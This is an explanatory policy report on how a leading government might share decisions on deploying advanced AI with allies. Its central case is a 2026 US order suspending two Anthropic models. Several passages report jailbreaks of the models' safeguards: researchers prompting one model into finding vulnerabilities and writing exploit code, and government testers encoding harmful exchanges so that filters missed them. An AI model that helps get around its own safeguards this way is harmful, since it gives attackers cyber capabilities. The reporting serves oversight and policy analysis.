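# Giving other governments a share in decisions to deploy advanced AI while the leading government keeps control

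## What a share in deployment decisions means

Deploying an AI system means putting it to use after training, whether inside the company that built it, with a few chosen customers, in a government, or on the open market. Very few countries host companies that can train the most capable systems, and the United States hosts most of those companies. The leading government is the one in that position, with legal and physical power over what the companies do with their models. Other governments mostly learn about deployment decisions after they are made. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Trump administration was keeping allies away from the strongest American models while criticising Europe for lacking a robust AI industry.

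A range of arrangements exists between sole control and joint control. In these, the leading government grants other governments a partial decision right, meaning any right to take part in a decision without being able to decide it alone. The leading government keeps primary authority, which is the power to make the final decision when the parties disagree or when no rule covers the case. Allies have bargained over such arrangements for nuclear weapons, military bases and satellites since the 1940s, but for AI they exist mainly as proposals.

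### The proposal

Michel Justen (2024) gave an early statement of the idea for AI in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 August 2024. The essay has a long list of things the United States could offer other states in return for their cooperation on AI, from money and energy to monitored use of American models and protection under the nuclear umbrella. One item, grouped under "seats at the table", is decision rights, or "control rights". The United States could keep primary control and still give other states some way to contribute to deliberations on "if, how, and when to use certain advanced systems". Justen left the mechanism open.

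The essay treats all of this as trade, with the Marshall Plan as precedent. In exchange for benefits, Justen wanted other states to join a coalition whose members regulate AI at home and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. He also wanted the exchange to secure the American lead, which might let American developers slow down and do more safety work. Small benefits may be enough to get small commitments, but Justen doubted that they would persuade a state to give up its own advanced AI programme. If China agreed to stop, for example, it would be giving up its programme while a rival kept complete control of the technology and could walk away from the deal. In a tense moment, China might prefer to attack American data centres.

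Justen distinguished benefit-sharing, which leaves relative power largely unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. Justen's examples of power-sharing include a veto over key development and deployment decisions, as well as handing over offensive military technology or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can run). A veto transfers no technology, but it shifts power because it takes an option away from Washington and gives the partner something to bargain with. By contrast, giving a partner a monitored account on an American model leaves Washington's options unchanged, and Washington can close the account whenever it likes.

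Justen called the distinction between benefit-sharing and power-sharing fuzzy, and decision rights are an example. Justen lists "some sort of decision rights", which could mean a briefing or a veto, among the things that would probably not make the United States lose its lead, but notes that seats carrying significant power are better thought of as power-sharing. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* avoids this difficulty by limiting the term "benefit-sharing" to efforts to widen access to AI's economic and social benefits, which excludes a say over deployment.

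Justen also doubted whether the American government would have much to share, since the gains might stay with the companies. The government has, however, used its power to restrict models, suspending two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

### Six decisions under one word

The deployment of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, involved several separate events.

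Anthropic had the model available inside the company for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, a safety organisation, said it expects the most advanced future systems to be used internally first as well. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that the rules for frontier AI focus on systems offered to outside users, although Maheshwari and colleagues point out that California, New York and the European Union now have frameworks that also call for risk reports on internal use. A foreign government whose rights began at public release would therefore have no say over a system's earlier internal use.

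Anthropic next decided to release Mythos Preview to selected partners. It gave access to eleven named launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. When it later added partners, it looked for those whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. On 30 April 2026 the White House told the company that it opposed extending access to roughly 70 more organisations, according to press reports collected in AI Law Wiki's *News White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos 2026* (2026).

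Government and military use was handled separately. Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that in April 2026 officials were negotiating to use Mythos inside federal agencies while other parts of the government were trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk. An ally might care much more about whether American forces use such a model to break into foreign networks than about how civilian agencies use it.

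The remaining decisions are public release, release of the weights, and withdrawal. A company that sells public access through its own servers can quickly cut a customer off, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have already copied. A veto over either kind of release lets a partner keep a system out of use, while a veto over withdrawal lets it keep a system running, perhaps after the leading government has concluded that the system is dangerous. An agreement that mentions only "deployment" leaves it unclear which of these powers a partner has.

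### Five kinds of right

In a hypothetical case, an American company has trained a model, Heron, that can write attacks on factory control systems as readily as it can repair them. The company wants to put Heron on public sale on 1 March, and the US government is inclined to allow it. Japan, which has many factories exposed to such attacks, has some right in the decision.

If Tokyo has a right to notice, it learns of the release in advance, perhaps on 1 February. It can warn its factories and complain, but it cannot delay the release. The usefulness of notice depends largely on how much time it leaves, so a message on 28 February would meet the formal requirement but be of little use to Tokyo.

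Consultation obliges Washington to hear Tokyo before it decides, but leaves the decision to Washington. In the *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957), an international arbitral tribunal considered how much such a duty requires. France planned to dam a lake in the Pyrenees and divert water that naturally flowed into Spain, returning the same volume by tunnel before it reached Spanish farmers. An 1866 agreement required prior notice of such works, but Spain argued that France also needed Spanish consent. The tribunal sided with France. It reasoned that requiring consent would give Spain a "right of veto" that could paralyse France's authority over its own territory, and said it would accept such a restriction only on clear and convincing evidence.

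France still had to consider every Spanish interest at stake, satisfy those interests as far as its own allowed, and show that it was genuinely trying to reconcile the two. Breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals could all count as violations. By that standard, Washington could not sign Heron's release order the night before its meeting with the Japanese, but it could sign the day after if it had given their interests the same consideration.

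The case also shows the risk of relying on assurances. According to the tribunal's account of the facts, the French foreign ministry told the Spanish ambassador in 1920 that the question could be definitively resolved only with Spain's agreement, but France still won the case. A partner that wants a veto over something on another state's territory should have it written clearly into a treaty.

A consent right is a veto, so Heron cannot be released if Japan refuses. Japan cannot order a release or rewrite its terms, but it can ask for something in return for its consent, which might be two months of early access for Japanese utilities.

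A weighted vote brings in more partners and gives each a number of votes, usually in proportion to its investment. Suppose the United States holds 40 votes in 100, Japan 20, Britain and Germany 15 each, and the Netherlands 10. If a release needs more than half the votes, the four partners together have 60 and can approve Heron over American objections. If it needs two thirds, they can't, but Washington can't approve it alone either and must win over at least two of them. If Washington holds 51 votes and a simple majority is enough, it decides everything and the partners are in effect only consulted. Weighted voting ranks above a consent right only in that partners acting together may be able to force a decision through, and a single small member would usually prefer the veto that a consent right provides.

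Joint authorisation uses a technical lock to enforce the right to consent. Heron, for example, might run only after an American and a Japanese official had each entered a key. Washington can break a promise to seek consent and face the diplomatic consequences later, but if the lock works, it cannot start that copy of Heron without Tokyo's key.

### Who decides in practice

Japan could hold the strongest right on paper and still have little influence over Heron. Economists have a standard model of this gap from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In the model, a principal holds the right to decide and an agent works for her. They face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The principal has probability E of learning what each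 project is worth, and the agent has probability e. If she knows, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent knows, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could turn out badly and his favourite has some value for her too. The probability that she accepts a proposal she cannot judge is therefore (1 − E) × e. If the principal is informed 30% of the time and the agent 80%, this happens in 56% of cases, even though she could legally overrule him every time.

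Japan would be in the principal's position if it had a right of consent over Heron but no testing team. It would rely on Washington and the company for what it knows about Heron, and would usually consent. Washington can come to depend on the company in the same way. Aghion and Tirole found that urgency and overload shift real authority further towards the agent. The same happens when several superiors can intervene only if they all agree, as with five allies who could stop a release only by unanimous vote.

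An uninformed veto-holder can demand evidence before approving a proposal. In the model, the principal rubber-stamps the agent's favourite project only if she prefers it to no project at all. Aghion and Tirole note that when some proposals would do her real harm, she can withhold approval until the agent produces verifiable evidence that rules those out. Japan, for example, could refuse to sign until it had seen Heron's test results.

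But a veto can also reduce the information an ally receives. In the model, an agent whom the principal can overrule will help her become better informed only if he expects to do well when she gets her way. If their aims differ enough, he withholds information. An agent who has the final say always benefits when the principal is better informed. By this logic, Washington might tell Japan less if Japan had a right of consent than if it had only a right to be consulted, at least where the two governments want different things.

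Some decisions will fall outside what the agreement lists. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguished specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then finds that another print run would be profitable. The contract has no clause about extra runs, so the owner of the press decides. Suppose the agreement on Heron requires Japanese consent to "public release". In May the company sets a thousand copies of Heron to work on designing its successor, and in June an American intelligence agency asks for a version of its own. Neither is a public release, so whoever controls the weights and the data centres decides. Because the technology acquires new uses every few months, the decisions left out of the agreement could soon matter more than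 those it covers.

Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt applied this reasoning to governments in their book *Contracting States* (2009). In a paper from the same year, *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America*, Spruyt gives the example of a country that grants another state residual rights over a territory so that the second state can extract oil. If the territory later proves useful as an airfield, the second state has the right to use it for that too. The holder of residual rights also has a strong bargaining position whenever the parties renegotiate, sometimes against a far more powerful state. Uzbekistan had residual control over an American base on its soil, and in 2005 it expelled the Americans after Russia signalled that it would be a less intrusive partner.

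In AI, the leading government would hold both the residual rights and most of the power. Under Spruyt's theory, the party in that position is the one that must make its promises believable. The theory also suggests that weak states will hesitate to sign open-ended agreements unless the strong state binds itself by passing its residual rights to a third party, which a leading government can hardly do if it wants to keep primary authority.

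### What keeping primary authority requires

Keeping primary authority is therefore fairly demanding, and a government can keep it for one deployment decision but not for another. The government must be able to carry out its own choice over its partners' objections and to block their choices. It needs residual control, meaning the right to decide anything the agreement doesn't cover. Its authority is only formal unless it also has physical control of the system and enough independent knowledge to judge what the company and the partners tell it.

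Notice and consultation always leave the final decision with the leading government. A consent right lets other governments block the deployments it covers, so a leading government that grants one keeps primary authority over deployment as a whole only if the right covers a narrow, named class of cases. A weighted vote leaves the decision with the leading government if its own votes are enough both to approve and to block. Under joint authorisation, the leading government cannot use the locked copy alone, but it gives up little if it keeps an unlocked copy elsewhere.

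One intermediate design is what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can overrule him afterwards, but doing so is hard enough that she does it only when much is at stake. Impeachment is one of their examples. A leading government might likewise accept a Japanese veto that it could override only by, say, publicly stating its reasons and winning a vote in Congress. The weakness is that the government cannot commit to overriding only in the right cases if nobody can list those cases in advance. Grossman and Hart found the same weakness in ownership.

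Aghion and Tirole also propose that, leaving aside the effect on effort, the principal should hand over decisions where losing control would hurt her little and having it would benefit the agent a lot. For Heron, that might mean giving Japan a veto over operations run through Japanese networks, while Washington decides on public release.

### Reasons to share and reasons to refuse

A leading government might share deployment decisions because it wants something from other governments that it cannot easily take. Justen mentions allies such as Taiwan, which could secure the supply of critical inputs and support stronger export controls against competitors. Partners could also fund data centres, and investors tend to want votes. A state might also agree not to build its own systems if it had a say over American ones and believed it would keep that say even if the United States gained a large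 lead.

The remaining argument for sharing is that it could make it harder for the leading government to abuse its power. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider a project whose AI becomes so capable that the project in practice becomes a world government. They suppose a 20% chance that any one democratic leader has authoritarian impulses. If four leaders would have to collude to seize control, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This calculation treats the four leaders as independent, which allied leaders facing the same crisis may not be. It also assumes that each government has some meaningful control, so partners with only a right to be notified would not lower the figure. MacAskill and Hadshar favour fixed, weighted votes, partly because equal votes would give around 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the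 United States, which would make the United States less likely to accept the arrangement.

The plainest objection to sharing is delay. France and Spain first exchanged notes about Lake Lanoux in 1917 and got a ruling in 1957. Even the three months France allowed for the last round of talks would be about twice the six weeks that Mythos Preview is known to have been in internal use. Sharing could also lead to leaks, because a partner needs detailed knowledge of a model to judge it. Justen warns that sharing some technological benefits could give thieves more ways to reach the weights. Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, may have helped nuclear weapons spread. Justen also warns that states expecting a reward for slowing down might first speed up to have more to bargain with. States left outside the arrangement may see little benefit in it. *The Politics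 of AI Benefit Sharing*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, warns that strategic sharing led by the United States could further concentrate power in Washington and Beijing.

MacAskill and Hadshar's arithmetic also implies a risk of deadlock. If five partners each had a veto and each independently refused one release in ten, about 41% of releases would face at least one veto, including some that Washington and the other four partners all wanted.

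## The June 2026 American order suspending two Anthropic models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using Anthropic's two newest models. By about ten that night, nobody could use them, including Americans. No ally had a right to advance notice of the decision or to object to it. The episode shows how a leading government can act when it holds primary authority over deployment and shares none of it.

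### From a voluntary preview to a shutdown

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Donald Trump had set out a much gentler procedure in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for that class, using a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. A developer that joins gives the federal government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and works with the government to choose those partners. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), lobbying had reportedly cut the access period from 90 days.

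Trump's text makes this vetting voluntary and states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, although Martin (2026) described the vetting as compulsory in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. The text does not mention allied governments. An ally's security agency might become a trusted partner, but only after the Americans and only if Washington and the company picked it.

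Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and officials did not object.

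On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, phoned administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

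The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Every organisation on the list was American, as Chatham House noted. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

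### A licence requirement in a private letter

The Commerce Department administers American export controls on civilian technology with military uses. Its rules let it send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave any of them access without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

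The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the ban also covered Canadians and Japanese. Lutnick also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But Fable users receive only answers to their prompts, not the model's weights or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it has said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

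The department's best reply is probably that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this weak because engineers can also slowly work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports. If access is not a release, the department had no authority over foreigners inside the United States. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. An ally seeking relief from an American court would have to expect a much longer wait.

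The procedure also left out the part of the American government that deals with allies. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, had told a House committee that "is informed" letters do not require those departments' formal sign-off and that this one had no interagency review. Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked whether Lutnick had bypassed the interagency and public notice process in the emerging-technology statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

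### Why Americans lost access too

The order's terms allowed American citizens to keep using both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States.

Many people also use a model without logging in to it. A company may have built Fable 5 into its sales software, its coding tools, or automated agents that pass along requests from staff in several countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, warns that any of these uses could break the rule if the person using the model was a foreign employee or contractor. To block only foreign users, Anthropic would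 have needed its customers to check their own users' nationality, which it could not arrange in an evening.

For a short time this gave allies some accidental protection, because Washington could not shut them out without also shutting out American banks and software firms, which had reason to complain. The 26 June letter ended that protection by replacing a test of each user's nationality with a list of approved organisations, which is far easier to enforce. American defenders on the list could then regain access to Mythos 5 while allied defenders waited.

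### The reason for the order, and the evidence

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In this case, Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and once it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

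The strongest argument for the government is that it needed to act quickly. Fable 5 was already on sale to the public, and if the technique had unlocked the model's full attack capabilities, criminals and hostile states could have used them while discussions continued. Officials had also tried persuasion first. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above should go through the administration, so that the government could make sure its own systems were ready.

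British testing also gave some independent reason for concern. On 9 June, Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, wrote that its team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. SiliconANGLE (2026) linked his post to the order, but this is unconfirmed, and both Anthropic and Axios trace the order to Amazon's report.

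Later tests make the report look less alarming. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it gave Moussouris the report. Still, the government has offered little in reply. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and when members asked who had made it, he pointed to the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic says that researchers at that centre consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily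 strong.

In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the US government expanded early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government therefore knew more about future models after the dispute, and it didn't have to share this knowledge with its allies. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think-tank RUSI, objects that the June executive order bases access on criteria that no outsider can see.

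### How many foreign organisations had access

Press counts of the organisations with earlier access to Mythos disagree. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* puts the programme at around 150 organisations after an expansion in June, while Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) gives 200 institutions in 15 countries. The larger figure would make sense if the 150 had joined about 50 original partners, but The Next Web presents 150 as the total. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported a statement from Anthropic that referred to select organisations in "more than 15 countries".

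These figures probably overstate how much access the order removed. Al Jazeera's count is for Mythos Preview, the older model, and Anthropic announced the June expansion a week before Mythos 5 launched. The company said the order didn't affect its other models, so organisations using the Preview may have kept it. Anthropic has said only that a small number of organisations had Mythos 5.

It is also unclear whether ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ever had access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) says both that Anthropic was still discussing access with the agency and that the agency lost access it already had. Chatham House says that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June and that the EU lost it days later. Most likely, the agency had an offer that it had not yet been able to use.

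### What allies asked for and what they got

European partners lost access with no notice and no date for its return, The Next Web reported. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work found it switched off. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a close ally would be "completely illogical", in a story that Awesome Capital reposted as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). The official had a point, since a flaw in the safeguards is as dangerous in British hands as in American ones, but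 the order would have let Americans keep using the models despite that danger.

The European Commission first responded that the controls should not discriminate (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong and that the lesson was to diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). His remark that nobody had done anything wrong fits the legal position, because Washington had made its allies no promise that the order would break.

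The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations, speaking mainly to Lutnick, raised a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use the restricted models. The White House replied that it had "an open line of communication with our allies". French President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and pleaded forcefully for access, according to Newsday (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment.

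The summit ended without a scheme, but the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, and Macron predicted progress on access in the coming weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). RUSI says the leaders did not discuss the directive when they met the AI companies. Even if that is right, the accounts of Macron and the diplomats show that allies raised the matter with the Americans elsewhere at the summit.

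The allies at Evian mostly wanted access. A trusted partner could have used Mythos 5, but Washington would still have decided who counted as trusted and for how long, so the scheme was benefit-sharing in Justen's sense. Macron came closer to asking for a share in decisions when he said the countries' agencies should first cooperate on security, government to government, but that would still have fallen well short of requiring Washington to consult its allies before the next order.

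Anthropic may have gained more at Evian than any ally did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump there, and Trump later said that the company was no longer a national security threat. The European Union negotiated with the White House too, but the 26 June list contained no Europeans. The controls ended for everyone on 30 June, but Anthropic was still working with the US government on when its foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

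NATO leaders were due to meet in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. European governments had been demanding access to the most capable cyber models, but an official told Politico that AI and cyber would get only brief mentions in the closing statement, according to The Next Web. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO cyber policy, expected informal talks alongside the summit because allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on. The State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

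Anthropic eventually supplied Mythos 5 to ENISA, at about the time British officials were complaining that their institute had not received the newer Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### Who can block an American deployment

In practice the Commerce Department can block a release, whatever the courts eventually decide about its authority. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary framework.

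After the June order, the American government may be able to restrict a model's release just by asking. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the process was not "optimal". One person familiar with the Anthropic case described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Allied governments have no formal role in this arrangement.

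Congress had not replaced the order with a statute by early December 2026. That month, the AI policy publication Transformer described three proposals in "The strongest AI bills yet": Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

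All of these powers would go to American officials. A foreign government would get a formal role only if Congress wrote one into the law, though a regulator could choose to consult allies. The MONITOR Act's approval step would at least give allies a predictable time to comment, unlike a private letter sent three days after a release.

### What notice, consultation or consent would have changed

A right to notice would have given allies less than a day's warning, even if Washington had told them as soon as it learned of the problem. Amazon called on Thursday evening, and the directive went out on Friday afternoon. If Washington had told allies when it first gave Anthropic a deadline, they would have had about nine hours before users lost Fable 5. That might have been enough time for a hospital to move its most important work to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but it would not have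 changed the decision.

Consultation could have improved the decision. Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and could have told Washington how serious Amazon's finding looked compared with its own findings. Any realistic agreement would let the leading government act first in an emergency and consult afterwards, so the models would probably still have been suspended on Friday night. A duty to consult would have mattered more over the following two weeks. Under the Lake Lanoux tribunal's standard, Washington would have had to seriously consider power companies and hospitals in allied countries before approving an all-American list, although it could still have approved it.

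The effect of a consent right depends on the decision it covers. A veto over the 9 June release would have been little use to governments that wanted the model. A veto over withdrawal would have let one ally keep Fable 5 running while Washington believed it was dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with primary authority. A narrower right, to block any restoration that excluded partners, could have delayed the 26 June list until it included some allied organisations. But that delay would also have kept Mythos 5 from American defenders, who repair software that the allies use too.

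An agreement giving partners a say would have to cover any American action that cuts off their access, whichever law the government uses. Lutnick used a rule about exports for military intelligence to stop a deployment. If the agreement covered only "deployment decisions", Washington could argue that an export licence did not count as one.

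## British pre-release testing and the European Union's market powers

Britain and the European Union can influence the deployment of American models without Washington giving them a say. Britain does so by testing models before release, with the companies' permission, and the EU does so through a law on what companies may sell in its market. Most other countries have to bargain for access, often by offering sites and electricity for data centres.

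### What British testing can change

The British government's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, measures what the most advanced models can do and how easily people could misuse them. Leading developers have let it test models before release, but only voluntarily (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A developer can therefore refuse access, allow too little time, or ignore the results.

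The results have still changed safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that testers from the institute and its American counterpart had built a universal jailbreak, which encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters guarding Claude against misuse missed them. Anthropic then restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of attack rather than only the one example. This is the company's own account, and because it credits both institutes, the British share of the work is unclear.

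Anthropic wanted to fix that weakness anyway. A finding that counts against releasing a model at all is more awkward for a company. For example, the institute reported progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 on the day Anthropic put the model on sale. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the institute has information but no formal authority, so its influence depends on how closely the company's aims match its own.

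### The White House request of September 2026

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

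The official explanation, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. This concern is reasonable for a model that finds software flaws, because it could leak from any extra organisation that holds it early. But a senior official also told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

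Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it released only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI declined to comment, so what it did is less clear.

British testers probably lost more with Mythos 5.1 than with Opus 5.5. They missed the period in which their findings could have shaped the launch of Opus 5.5, but they could use it as customers once it was on public sale. They could not get access to Mythos 5.1 that way. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add international partners "as quickly as possible", so the date depended partly on that government.

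Even a request that only puts Britain second in the queue can leave it very little time for testing. If American agencies use the full 30 days that Trump's June executive order allows them and the company plans to launch on day 35, Britain has five days to test the model, and the company has less than that to fix any problems Britain finds. A launch on day 30 would leave Britain no time to test before release.

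On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions about the report. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain and wrote that the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation.

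The reversal removed an obstacle but did not oblige anyone to give Britain access. Britain's position is therefore weaker than if it had a right to notice, which would require someone to tell it about a release in advance. The institute often learns far more than a notice would contain, because it can examine the model itself. But it relies on the company's permission and, since September, the White House's tolerance, and either can end the arrangement without breaking a promise.

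Washington did not need a legal order to interrupt the testing, because the companies had good reason to comply with a request after the June suspension. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain could make its access more secure with a law requiring tests before a model goes on sale there, or with an American commitment not to interfere. Even with such a law, a company could skip the tests by staying out of the British market.

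### How the European Union can stop a model

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains. Companies with the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

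The AI Office would normally start a case by requesting documents or information. If the answers are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the Act, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

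*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out what access the Commission can demand, including access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing, whereas Britain's institute can only request all these measures.

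The AI Office may not have enough people to use this access well. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can appoint outside experts. But it must check their independence, including any contracts with the company in the previous 12 months, which could rule out some of the people who know the models best.

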